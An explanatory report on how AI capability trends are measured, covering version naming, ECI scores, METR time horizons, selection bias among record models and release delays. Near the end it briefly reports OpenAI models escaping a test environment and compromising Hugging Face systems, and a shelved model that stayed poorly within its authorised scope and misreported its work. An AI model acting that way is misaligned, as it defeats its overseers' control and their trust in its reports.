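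| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 February 2026 | 152.2 | 141 | 5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 155.9 | 133 | 3.7 |

Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 5, the two updates that reached a new whole number, brought the two smallest gains. The October update to Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept its old name but gained 4.3 points, slightly more than the 3.8 points gained over the 15 months between GPT-4 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The October model's score is uncertain, with a 90% interval from 129.9 to 138.7, so the true gain may have been close to zero or about twice as large.

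### How a planned GPT-5 became GPT-4.5

OpenAI chose the names GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 late, after it had seen results. In March 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted by Fortune (2025) that other releases would come before "a GPT-5-like model called that, or not called that". The company was then working on a large model code-named Orion. In December 2024 the Wall Street Journal still described Orion as the project known as GPT-5 and reported that it had been in development for more than 18 months, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future*. *GPT 5*, a web page that tracks the model, quotes more of the Journal's report, which describes at least two large training runs that fell short of researchers' hopes. The newspaper's sources said that Orion was at best better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify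 the cost of running it.

OpenAI released Orion on 27 February 2025 as GPT-4.5, the last of its models to rely on the older approach of scaling up pretraining (Fortune, 2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, citing The Information, attributes the lower number to Orion's disappointing gains and says that as late as June 2025 OpenAI considered none of the models it was developing strong enough to be called GPT-5. Altman was less definite when an interviewer asked whether users could tell GPT-5 from a very good GPT-4.5. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-5 is "probably coming sometime this summer"* quotes him as replying that the company could keep improving 4.5 "or at some point you could call it five". OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025.

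If a company saves whole numbers for models that did well, a disappointing model gets a decimal and drops out of the comparison, so the jumps between whole numbers look large partly because of how the company chose the names. The anonymous sources behind these reports may not know everything that went into OpenAI's decision, but their account fits the scores. GPT-4.5 has an ECI of 137.6, five points below o1, a reasoning model OpenAI released ten weeks earlier. It also scores almost the same as GPT-4.1, which has a lower number and came out almost seven weeks later.

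### One number, several models

Much of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came in a separate series, the reasoning models o1 and o3, which OpenAI built on GPT-4o, according to The Decoder. The size of the jump to GPT-5 therefore depends on which model counts as its predecessor. The gain is 12.4 points in 161 days (28 points a year) when measured from GPT-4.5, but 2.9 points in 113 days (fewer than 10 a year) when measured from o3. The higher rate includes the gain from the change to reasoning, which OpenAI had already made in o1, before those 161 days began. The name "o3" also referred to different versions, and the public one did worse than the internal one on a hard puzzle benchmark.

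GPT-5 is also more than one model. OpenAI describes it as a "unified system" made up of a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chooses between them. A benchmark score applies to one of these models at a particular setting, so a user who gets an answer from the fast model may see much less improvement than the score suggests.

Scores can differ more within a version number than between version numbers. GPT-5.5 Instant scores 15 points below GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released Instant twelve days later. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as three models, Sol, Terra and Luna, with scores of 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2. Sol scores slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out in April.

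New tiers also complicate comparisons between versions. Anthropic had long used three names, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, and then added others, including Claude Mythos Preview. Its public scores appear to step up with that model. In June and July 2026 it released Claude Fable 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, in that order. Anyone who read them as successive versions would see a 6.6-point fall and then a 5.7-point rise in under seven weeks. Comparing Sonnet with Sonnet or Opus with Opus avoids this problem, although a company can still change the size and price of a tier between versions.

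### Jump, rate and gap

A jump can be related to the pace of progress without using version numbers at all. Suppose capability rises at a steady rate r, and a developer releases two versions a time g apart. Then

measured jump = r × g + (e₂ − e₁)

where e₁ and e₂ are the measurement errors in the earlier and later scores. On the ECI the jump is in points and r in points a year. For time horizons the jump is in doublings, and r is the number of doublings a year. If the errors are small, dividing the jump by the gap gives the rate.

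OpenAI's last three whole-number versions show why it matters to divide a jump by the time between releases. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 came out 877 days later. In an earlier edition of the ECI, Epoch AI scored them at 125.8 and 150, a jump of 24.2 points, or about 10 points a year. GPT-6 Astra came out 392 days after GPT-5, on 3 September 2026, and scored about 17 points higher, or about 16 points a year. The second jump was almost a third smaller than the first, but the yearly pace was more than 50% faster.

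Measurement error is unlikely to reverse that result. In the earlier edition, GPT-4's 90% interval ran from 114.6 to 132.7. If its true score were at the low end, the jump to GPT-5 would have been 35 points, or just under 15 a year, still below Astra's figure. The later edition has a narrower interval for GPT-4, which puts the pace from GPT-4 to GPT-5 between 8 and 12 points a year. GPT-5 has no interval because Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing it at 150 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130. Astra's score is also uncertain. The other top models of 2026 have intervals of about three points on either side, and an error of that size would put the pace from GPT-5 to Astra between 13 and 19 points a year.

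The average of 10 points a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5 combines a slow period with a fast one. The original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the highest-scoring model when it appeared in June 2024. The best score rose by 3.8 points in the 464 days from GPT-4 to that release, or 3 a year, and by 20 points in the 413 days from then to GPT-5, or 18 a year. On these figures, most of the speed-up came before GPT-5, and progress since GPT-5 has been no faster than in the year before it.

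The Sonnet series also fits the formula fairly well. It gained 25.9 points in 740 days, or 12.8 a year. At that pace, the six gaps between releases would have brought gains of 3.0 to 4.9 points, and four of the six actual gains were within one point of the prediction. The exceptions were the jump to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was 3.1 points larger than predicted, and the next jump, which was 2.5 points smaller. An overestimate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would produce this pattern, but Anthropic calls it its first "hybrid reasoning" model, so some of the jump was probably real.

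### Why later versions can feel like smaller steps

When GPT-5 appeared, some commentators saw a slowdown because it seemed a smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. New Scientist wrote that the gains on many benchmarks were smaller this time. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* responds that the public experienced the two advances very differently. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3, and few people used the models in between. ChatGPT, the first that many people tried, launched in late 2022 with technology nearly a year old. When GPT-4 replaced it a few months later, users got well over a year's progress at once. After GPT-4, companies released new models almost as soon as they had trained them, so users had already seen much of the improvement by the time GPT-5 arrived.

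It is hard to tell from benchmarks which advance was larger. Epoch AI found dramatic gains in both, but it used different tests for each, chosen because they were widely cited at the time and the older model struggled with them. The two sets of gains are therefore not measured on the same scale.

More frequent releases make each jump smaller, even if capability grows at a constant pace. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year. Since February 2024, the lead has changed 17 times and models have held it for a median of about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee, cited in The Decoder. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, it rises 1.9 points in seven weeks, which is less than the margin of error on most of the leading models' scores.

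OpenAI twice released a new version 28 days after the last. GPT-5.2 scored 3.7 points above GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3 points above GPT-5.3 Codex, a model specialised in programming. These gains are equivalent to 48 and 4 points a year. At a steady 14 points a year, scores would rise 1.1 points in 28 days, and ordinary errors in the scores could explain why both gains differ from that.

### An apparent slowdown in 2025

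The same problem can make time horizons seem to slow down. METR's table of January 2026 gives these estimates on the TH1.1 task suite, with 95% intervals in brackets:

- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 February 2025: 60 minutes (32 to 106)
- o3, 16 April: 121 minutes (74 to 201)
- GPT-5, 7 August: 214 minutes (117 to 480)
- Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November: 320 minutes (170 to 729)

The doubling time for each pair is the gap divided by the number of doublings. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3, for example, the horizon grew by a factor of 2.02, or 1.01 doublings, in 51 days, so the doubling time is 50 days. The last column below repeats the calculation for the same four models with the older TH1 estimates, which METR lists in the same table.

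| Models | Gap in days | Growth on TH1.1 | Doubling time on TH1.1 | Doubling time on TH1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 2.0× | 50 days | 68 days |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 1.8× | 137 days | 204 days |
| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.5× | 188 days | 102 days |
| First to last | 273 | 5.3× | 113 days | 115 days |

In the TH1.1 column, progress appears to slow sharply during 2025. On TH1, progress is slowest in the middle period and then doubles in pace, even though the models and dates are identical and most of the tasks are the same. The doubling time from the first model to the last, however, hardly differs between the two suites. Small errors in the estimates for individual models can greatly change the pairwise figures, but they have little effect on the figure for the whole period.

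A steady pace also fits the TH1.1 estimates well. A straight line fitted to the four estimates on a logarithmic axis has a doubling time of 120 days and is within 25% of every estimate. Even in the narrowest of the four intervals, for o3, the upper end is 2.7 times the lower. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than these intervals suggest, but errors much smaller than the intervals could still produce the apparent slowdown.

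An error in the measured horizon of a middle model distorts the jumps on either side of it in opposite directions. Overestimating o3's horizon, for example, makes progress look faster before o3 and slower after it. If its true horizon were 90 minutes instead of 121, the doubling time would be 87 days before o3 and 90 days after it.

Errors also matter more when the gap is short. Suppose horizons really double every 120 days, and the combined error in two estimates is up to 0.3 doublings in either direction. With a 51-day gap, the calculated doubling time could be anywhere from 70 to 408 days. With a 273-day gap, the range narrows to 106–138 days, and with a two-year gap, to 114–126 days.

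Four models are too few to establish that the pace was constant in 2025 or to rule out a moderate slowdown or speed-up. The next jump, from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, gives a doubling time of about two months, but the newer model's horizon is too uncertain to conclude that the pace recovered sharply.

### Releasing only when the gain is large enough

The formula treats the release gap as independent of progress. A developer may instead wait until a new model is better than its last one by some minimum amount, c. Each jump is then close to c, and the gap is about c divided by r. With a threshold of five ECI points, a developer progressing at 6 points a year would release a version about every 304 days. At 14 points a year, it would release one about every 130 days. The jumps would be the same size, so only the gaps would show that the pace had more than doubled.

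A developer that releases on a fixed schedule produces the opposite pattern, with equal gaps and jumps that grow or shrink with the pace of progress. Dividing the jump by the gap gives the right rate under either policy, apart from measurement error. Readers can compare the pace across releases from jump size alone if the schedule is fixed, but not at all if the developer releases at a threshold.

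OpenAI seems to have required a minimum improvement for the name GPT-5 more than for a release. Its Orion model reportedly beat its existing models by too little to justify the running costs, and the company later reportedly had no candidate good enough to be called GPT-5. It still released Orion, as GPT-4.5, and it released o1, o3 and GPT-4.1 while it had no GPT-5. Anthropic seems to release its Sonnet models on something closer to a schedule. Five of the six gaps between them are 124 to 141 days long, while the gains range from 0.5 to 7.5 points.

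The industry as a whole has not kept to a fixed threshold either. According to The Decoder, the jumps between leading models have become smaller as well as more frequent. Under a fixed threshold, faster progress would have made them more frequent but left their size unchanged. Competition probably explains part of the change, since a company that waits for a large gain may lose customers to a rival that releases sooner.

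Even with a strict threshold, jumps would vary in size. Finished models arrive one at a time, so a developer may go from a gain that is slightly too small to one well above the minimum. Luck also affects test scores. If the threshold is five points, a model with a true gain of four may pass because it got lucky on the company's tests, while one with a true gain of five may fail. Models that pass will therefore tend to show larger gains on the tests used for the decision than on independent ones.

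If a developer releases a model only when it improves on the last one by a minimum amount, a long gap between releases is also evidence of the pace of progress. With a minimum of five points, 200 days without a release would imply progress of less than about 9 points a year. But the gap could also mean that the company had raised its minimum or was holding back a better model it had already finished.

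## Which models get onto the chart

A chart of frontier AI shows only some of the models that companies train. Developers decide which ones to release, and evaluators have time to test only some of those. On many charts, the trend line runs through only the record models, those that scored higher at release than every earlier model. These choices can make models look better or worse than they are, but they distort the apparent pace of progress only if their effect changes over time.

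### From trained models to tested ones

Developers may hold back a weak model because it isn't worth selling, or a strong one because it needs more safety testing. According to The Indian Express, METR's 2026 investigation of Anthropic identified an unreleased model from 2022 and three others that finished training between July and October 2026. METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, covers public models, so it omits models like these.

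Evaluators can't keep up with everything developers release. The Indian Express reports that METR has about 30 staff and that the major AI companies give it free computing credits in exchange for help testing their models. One evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, partly because staff often have to restart runs when the software breaks. To test an open model, staff also need a hosting company that won't store METR's private tasks.

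METR tends to prioritize models whose results will inform an assessment of risks from autonomous AI. It tests others to answer research questions or "just out of curiosity". It publishes a model's horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. METR's page, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without horizons.

One of these gaps is GPT-5.5, whose ECI of 158.7 is slightly higher than that of any model released before it. The data Epoch AI used in September 2026 instead lack a score for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR did test.

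The newest part of METR's chart can also be incomplete for weeks. METR added Claude Sonnet 4.5 one day after its release and Claude Opus 4.6 after 15 days, but GPT-5.2 took 55 days and Gemini 3 Pro took 77. Progress can seem to have stalled when a leading model hasn't been tested yet.

### What counts as a record

When METR moved to TH1.1, it left out models far from the frontier and some that developers had withdrawn (METR, 2026). GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed major changes to the scaffold. Record-setting models made up 17 of the original 33 but 11 of the 14 on the new suite. This selection is reasonable for a trend line meant to follow the leading models, but it makes the new chart less representative of models in general.

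Epoch AI fits its current ECI trend to the 13 record models released between September 2024 and June 2026. OpenAI made ten of them, Google DeepMind two and Anthropic one. Some models qualify or miss out by a fraction of a point. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record because it scored 0.3 points above GPT-5, although its 90% interval of 148.9 to 152.5 includes GPT-5's score of 150. Claude Opus 4.6 does not count because it scored 0.1 points below the best earlier model.

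Whether a model counts as a record also depends on which models it is compared with. Epoch AI keeps a separate list of records for non-reasoning models, and five of the ten models on it were not the best overall at release. GPT-4.5 is one of those five because o1 had already scored higher.

The measured growth rate also depends on which variant of a version is counted. The Pro variant of GPT-5.2 scored 1.8 points above the ordinary one, and the difference grew to 2.1 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Over the 259 days from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the ECI rose at 12 points a year if the ordinary GPT-5.5 is counted, and at 16.5 points a year if GPT-5.5 Pro, which set the record, is counted instead.

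### Why the best of several scores is usually too high

Suppose that n models have exactly the same ability θ. Each measured score is θ plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of σ (a measure of its typical size). Any one score is then right on average, but the highest of them is not, because the model with the luckiest error comes out on top. If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the highest score is on average

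θ + σ × m(n)

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n standard normal errors. With two models, the higher score exceeds their average by half the distance between them. That distance averages 2/√π, or 1.13 standard deviations, so m(2) is 0.56.

| Models of equal ability | m(n) | Average excess if σ is 2 ECI points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 points |
| 4 | 1.03 | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 1.42 | 2.8 points |

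An error of two points is realistic, because the 90% intervals of the top 2026 models extend about three points either way, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.8.

This bias need not affect the trend. If true ability rises at r points a year and the best score is always b points too high, the line sits b points too high but still has slope r. If b grows from b₀ to b₁ over T years, the measured pace becomes

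r + (b₁ − b₀)/T

If the number of near-equal frontier releases per quarter rose from two to eight, the bias would rise from 1.1 to 2.8 points, adding 1.7 points of false progress. If that happened within a year, true progress of 12.3 points would look like the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measures. Spread over three years, the same increase would add only about 0.6 points a year.

Competition at the frontier has not grown nearly that much since early 2024. In Epoch AI's data, between three and five models per quarter scored within three points of the best on their release day from spring 2024 to spring 2026, with no upward trend. With a margin of four points, the count rises from four per quarter in the first half of 2025 to between five and seven over the next year. Going from four equal models to six would raise the record score by about half a point, so record selection of this kind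 explains little of the recent trend.

The change from 2023 to 2024 was larger. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and no other model came within three points of its score until November, when OpenAI released a preview of GPT-4 Turbo. With σ at two points, going from one model to four would have added about two points to the best score. The measured gain from GPT-4 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet was only 3.8 points, so early progress may have been even slower than it looks, which would make the later speed-up larger.

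### When errors are shared or change in size

Errors in different models' scores are not fully independent, since an unusually easy set of tasks raises them all. An error that raises every score equally cannot help one model beat another. If any two errors have correlation ρ, the bias shrinks to

σ × √(1 − ρ) × m(n)

If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, going from two to eight models adds 1.2 points instead of 1.7. At a correlation of 0.75, it adds about 0.9. However, the shared part of the error can by itself change the slope of the trend if it changes between generations, for example if all developers start training on material similar to the benchmark.

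The same reasoning applies to time horizons, with errors measured in doublings. The usual error in METR's horizons, a factor of two in each direction, corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a doubling. Going from two to eight equally capable models would then add about 0.4 doublings to the highest measured horizon. If the number of models grew this much within a year while horizons really doubled every four months, the measured doubling time would be 3.5 months.

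The bias can also grow if the errors get larger, even when the number of competitors stays the same. This is a particular concern near the ceiling of METR's task suite, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 doublings. With four equally capable models, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.9 doublings adds another 0.4 doublings to the bias.

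Opus 4.6 shows why dramatic records call for caution. Its estimated horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, and Lee could not tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact. On the ECI, it scored only 1.7 points above GPT-5.2, which would imply a horizon about a quarter longer by the rule of thumb of five points per doubling. Opus 4.6 may be better at METR's kind of task than at the ECI's broader mix, but luck could also explain part of the difference.

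A line of record scores can rise even when there is no progress. Suppose companies release four equally able models every quarter for two years, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the first four scores is on average 1.03 standard deviations above the models' true ability, and the highest of all 32 is 2.07 above it, so the record rises by about two points. Fast progress limits this effect. If true ability rises 14 points a year, or 3.5 points a quarter, newer models soon beat a lucky old score.

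### All models, records or one developer

Plotting every model avoids having to pick the best ones, but the result then depends on which kinds of model have scores. The median ECI of newly released models rose from 109.6 between 1 July and 13 August 2023 to 155.2 in the same weeks of 2026, or 15 points a year. The best score to date rose more slowly, from 126.2 to 162.5, or 12 points a year. The rise in the median partly reflects a change in the mix of models, because half of the 2023 group had 34 billion parameters or fewer, and these smaller models all scored at least 20 points below GPT-4.

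A series of one developer's models is more uniform, but it also reflects changes in the developer's distance from the frontier. The developer's pace equals the frontier's pace plus the rate at which that gap closes. In an invented example, the frontier gains exactly 14 points every year.

| Year | Frontier | Company | Gap | Company's gain in the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 120 | 10 | – |
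| 1 | 144 | 134 | 10 | 14 |
| 2 | 158 | 158 | 0 | 24 |
| 3 | 172 | 172 | 0 | 14 |

Someone who saw only the company's scores up to year 2 would report that its progress had sped up by 70%, even though the frontier was advancing at the same pace as before. Catching up can add only ten points in total, so if the company gained 24 points again in year 3, it would be pushing the frontier forward faster.

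Meta's models showed a more extreme version of this pattern. Llama 3.1-405B, released in July 2024, was one point behind the best model. Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored only 4.1 points higher and was 11.6 points behind. A year later, Muse Spark scored 19.5 points higher than Maverick and cut the gap to 6.0. Between these two periods, Meta's rate of improvement rose from about 6 points a year to 19, while growth in the industry's best score slowed from 21 points a year to 14.

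A records-only series largely avoids this problem, because a company that is behind doesn't appear until it takes the lead. But it can miss a real acceleration at such a company. This matters for Anthropic, whose public acceleration Naam attributes largely to catching up. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's evidence included scores for every model Anthropic had built. That removes the effect of choosing which models to release, but not the effect of catching up.

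### Tasks chosen with models in mind

The choice of tasks can create a similar bias. Thomas Kwa of METR says the organisation mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, and he accepts that this could introduce selection bias. If the task writers are good at guessing what models will learn next, models will improve faster on their tasks than on comparable work outside the suite.

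Suppose a model two years from now can do half of all eight-hour tasks, so its true horizon is eight hours. If the writers guess well enough that the model can do 80% of the eight-hour tasks in the suite, a curve with a slope β of 0.6 gives a horizon of about 40 hours. Choosing tasks because today's models fail them also makes those models look weaker than they are, because some of the failures are bad luck. Part of the next generation's gain is therefore a return to normal.

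METR will probably face this problem repeatedly, because it has to write harder tasks whenever models get close to solving the hardest ones in a suite. It was planning longer tasks in February 2026, within weeks of introducing TH1.1. A suite of tasks far beyond current models would avoid some of the bias, but models would fail every task for a while.

Developers also train towards the skills that evaluators test. OpenAI and Anthropic compete over time-horizon scores, and reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the result. Kwa points out that any automatically gradable task can also be used for training. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to create gradable tasks that are more realistic than the ones companies train on, which he considers hard. Naam argues that automatic grading also favours well-defined problems. Witkin quotes METR's own list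 of ways its tasks differ from real work, which includes automatic scoring, no need to coordinate with other agents and few limits on resources.

Training of this kind can produce real skill on the tested tasks, but the gain shouldn't be treated as typical of all work. If every generation got the same boost, the chart would overstate time horizons but still show the right doubling time. The boost probably grew as developers expanded reinforcement learning. If so, the chart overstates how fast models improved on work they were not trained for.

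### Ways to reduce the bias

The simplest check on record selection is to follow fixed model lines. Google's Flash models went from 135.2 in December 2024 to 157.1 in August 2026, or 13 points a year, and Anthropic's Sonnet series rose at about the same pace. Both rates are close to the 14 points a year for record-setting models. A chart of records would leave out two Flash updates that scored lower than their predecessors. But if the first Flash score were 124.3, the low end of its 90% interval, the Flash pace would be near 20 points a year.

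Fixed model lines often contain too few models to give a precise rate. Regression on all models uses much more data, and it can include separate terms for each developer and model size so that a change in the mix of models doesn't count as progress. But it still measures the typical pace within those groups, so if only the leading company sped up, the average would change little.

New tasks can show whether developers have tuned their models to the old ones. When METR changed the TH1 suite, its estimates rose for all five of the 2025 models for which it lists both figures, and fell for two versions of GPT-4. Recent models should have done worse if developers had tuned them narrowly to TH1, so this is evidence against narrow tuning. It is not evidence against training aimed at software tasks in general, because all the new tasks came from the existing HCAST collection. The tasks METR added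 in November, which Newsroom America describes as much longer and more open-ended, are a more demanding test.

Evaluators could also remove most of the luck from records by choosing the winner on one half of the tasks and measuring it on the other, because luck on the first half would not raise the model's score on the second. But splitting the tasks makes the errors larger in both halves, which is a serious drawback when a suite has only a few dozen long tasks.

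Statistical methods can allow for errors without new tests. Epoch AI refits its trend to 500 resampled versions of the ECI and also allows for the scatter of models around the trend line. Based on scores up to August 2026, this gave a 90% range of 162 to 171 for a new record on 3 September, the day GPT-6 Astra appeared. Astra scored about 167, which is consistent with an unchanged trend. However, resampling doesn't by itself correct scores that are too high because of selection.

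One can also combine each score with the trend's prediction. Suppose the trend predicts 160 for a new model, models typically differ from the trend by 1.5 points, and the measured score is 164 with an error of 2 points. The measurement gets a weight of 1.5²/(1.5² + 2²), or 36%, so the best estimate is 160 + 0.36 × 4, about 161.4. The same calculation would also understate a real breakthrough, and only further tests of that model could show whether the extra points were luck.

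## Release delays and unreleased models

Once the models have been chosen, each needs a date. METR plots time horizons against release dates, but a model could also be dated by:

- the end of training, which developers rarely publish
- first internal use, when the developer's own staff start working with it
- announcement
- limited access, when selected customers or testers get it
- general release, when anyone can use it or pay to use it
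- evaluation, when an outside group tests it

The dates when a model is tested, announced and added to a chart can be months apart, and they don't always come in that order. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. Anthropic announced the model in early April and gave only selected organisations access. METR added the result to its chart on 8 May, about two months after the test, which is half a doubling period if time horizons double every four months. A chart limited to generally available models would have left out Mythos Preview that spring.

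OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* promised access for paying subscribers and developers "over the coming days". Limited and general release were therefore close together, although OpenAI had publicly discussed the unreleased model's cyber risks almost four weeks earlier. The Indian Express reported that the first of three internal Anthropic models finished training in July and was still unreleased on 5 November, so its release delay (the time between the end of training and release) was already more than three months.

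Dating a model by its announcement instead of its release can change the apparent pace. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. The doubling time from o3 to GPT-5 is 137 days measured from o3's release, but about 280 days measured from its announcement. Using the announcement date also means that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out between the two dates, is no longer a record model. The release date is safer here because the o3 that OpenAI showed in December was apparently not the version it released. The choice matters much less over long periods, since moving a model at one end of a six-year trend by four months changes the doubling time by only about 5%.

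### How a changing delay alters the slope

Suppose capability at the end of training rises at a steady rate b, so that a model finished at time s has a score of C₀ + bs. A model released at time t after a delay of d finished training at t − d. Plotted at its release date, its score is

C₀ + b(t − d)

If every model waits equally long, the line moves to the right by d and keeps its slope. If the delay changes, the slope becomes

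b(1 − d′)

where d′ is the change in delay per unit of calendar time. For time horizons, the score is the logarithm of the horizon and b is 1/T, where T is the true doubling time. The chart then shows a doubling time of T/(1 − d′).

With a true doubling time of four months, a change of four months in the delay over one year has these effects:

| Delay at start of year | Delay at end of year | d′ | Months of training progress released that year | Apparent doubling time |
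|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 months | −1/3 | 16 | 3 months |
| 4 months | 4 months | 0 | 12 | 4 months |
| 2 months | 6 months | +1/3 | 8 | 6 months |

In the first row, a model released at the start of the year had finished training six months earlier, and one released at the end of the year had finished two months earlier. The public therefore sees 16 months of progress in 12. This is a release-timing artefact, an apparent change of pace caused by when developers release models.

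Shrinking delays can explain only a limited amount of apparent acceleration. To make a steady pace look twice as fast for a year, the delay would have to shrink by a year, which is possible only if it starts at 12 months or more. The effect also weakens over longer periods. If the same four-month change took three years, the apparent doubling time would be 3.6 months with shrinking delays and 4.5 months with growing ones.

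Obsolete's account of quicker releases after GPT-4 suggests that release delays shrank. If they fell by six months over two years, a true doubling time of four months would have looked like 3.2 months. Shrinking delays would have made progress after GPT-4 look faster than it was, so they can't explain why the ECI rose so slowly at first.

On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. That trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it. If Anthropic had held the same model back until September, its score would have fallen on the earlier trend line.

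The formula assumes that the released model is as capable as the one that finished training, but developers may improve a model before release or restrict what it will do. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* reports that the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, such as writing working exploits for software flaws. On a test suite that includes these tasks, the public version could score lower than the model OpenAI trained.

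### The staircase between releases

The best public score stays flat until a better model comes out, then jumps. Plotted day by day, it looks like a staircase even if developers' internal progress is smooth. An estimate of the pace therefore depends on where its start and end dates fall on the steps.

Suppose horizons double every four months and a new record model appears every three months. Someone who measures from just after one release to just before another a year later sees only nine months of progress and calculates a doubling time of 5.3 months. Someone who measures from just before one release to just after another a year later sees 15 months of progress and calculates 3.2 months.

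In December 2025, one new model changed the doubling time calculated from METR's chart. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) compared o1, the best model of the previous Christmas, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the best METR had tested since. The time horizon had risen from 41 minutes to 2 hours 53 minutes, a fourfold increase in about a year and a doubling time of 5.8 months. On 19 December METR added Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. That makes the increase sevenfold and the doubling time 4.3 months.

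The first reading was out of date because METR needed time to test Opus 4.5, which had been public for 25 days by then. The stricter 80% measure would have shown little change, since the new model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

A reading taken just after a large release has the opposite problem. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought the quick succession of Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview might be the start of an acceleration, but that it was too early to tell. Mythos was a single data point, and the jump could have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic might be unable to sustain.

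Measuring from one record release to another avoids most of the staircase effect, because both measurements come right after a jump. Measurement errors and changes in release delays can still distort the result.

### When releases come more often

Most trend lines count each release as one point, so a year with twelve record-setting releases has far more influence on the fit than a year with one. This matters little if capability improves at a constant pace, but if the pace changes, the slope of a single fitted line depends partly on how often developers released models.

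Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepared its data in four ways to check for such effects. The first used every model that set a record on release. The second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third repeated each record score for every day until the next record. The fourth, daily interpolation, drew a straight line between successive records to get a value for every day.

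Carrying scores forward gives every day equal weight but creates a different bias, because the recorded score falls further behind the line joining the records until the next release. Frequent releases leave less time for this gap to grow, so a change from yearly to monthly releases raises the average score even if the pace of improvement is unchanged. Interpolating between records removes the gap and still gives every day equal weight.

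To see the size of these effects, imagine a frontier that gains 6 points a year for two years and 18 in the third. Developers release a record model at the start and after each of the first two years. In the third year, they release one either every quarter or every month. All scores are exact. A straight line fitted to the three years has these slopes, in points a year:

| Data used for the fit | Quarterly releases in year 3 | Monthly releases in year 3 |
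|---|---|---|
| One point per record release | 9.6 | 10.1 |
| Best score carried forward daily | 9.0 | 9.7 |
| Daily interpolation | 9.1 | 9.1 |

Only interpolation gives the same slope for both release schedules. It doesn't recover the average pace of 10 points a year, because no straight line fits a curved trend. It also assumes smooth progress between records and can't extend past the latest one, so the newest part of the trend stays unknown until another model beats the record.

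Epoch AI found that its main conclusions, including faster progress on three of four measures, held under all four methods. More frequent releases are therefore unlikely to explain that acceleration. But all four methods date models by their release, so they don't rule out an effect from changes in release delays.

### How delays changed in 2026

Commercial pressure has brought some releases forward. Storyboard18's *OpenAI fast-tracks GPT-5.2 launch after internal ‘code red’* describes an urgent push at OpenAI in December 2025 to answer Google's Gemini 3, in which the company paused projects outside its core business. Some of the time saved may have come from faster development rather than a shorter wait between training and release.

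Safety concerns restricted or delayed some releases in 2026. First, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview. Then, in July, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to deploy. Standart reports that OpenAI temporarily delayed GPT-6 Astra to strengthen safeguards before releasing it. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* noted that Astra still came a little under two months after GPT-5.6 and suggested it might be OpenAI's last major model for a while.

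In late September OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported on its work. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models after further incidents.

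The interruption was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. Bloomberg reported that training had resumed only recently, after OpenAI cut off the models' internet access.

Holding back a finished model delays its release but leaves the developer's internal capability unchanged, while a training pause slows progress itself. Both appear as a longer gap on a chart of release dates. It is unclear how much of GPT-6.2 Astra's training came before the September pause, so its 75-day gap cannot be divided between slower training and a longer wait for release.

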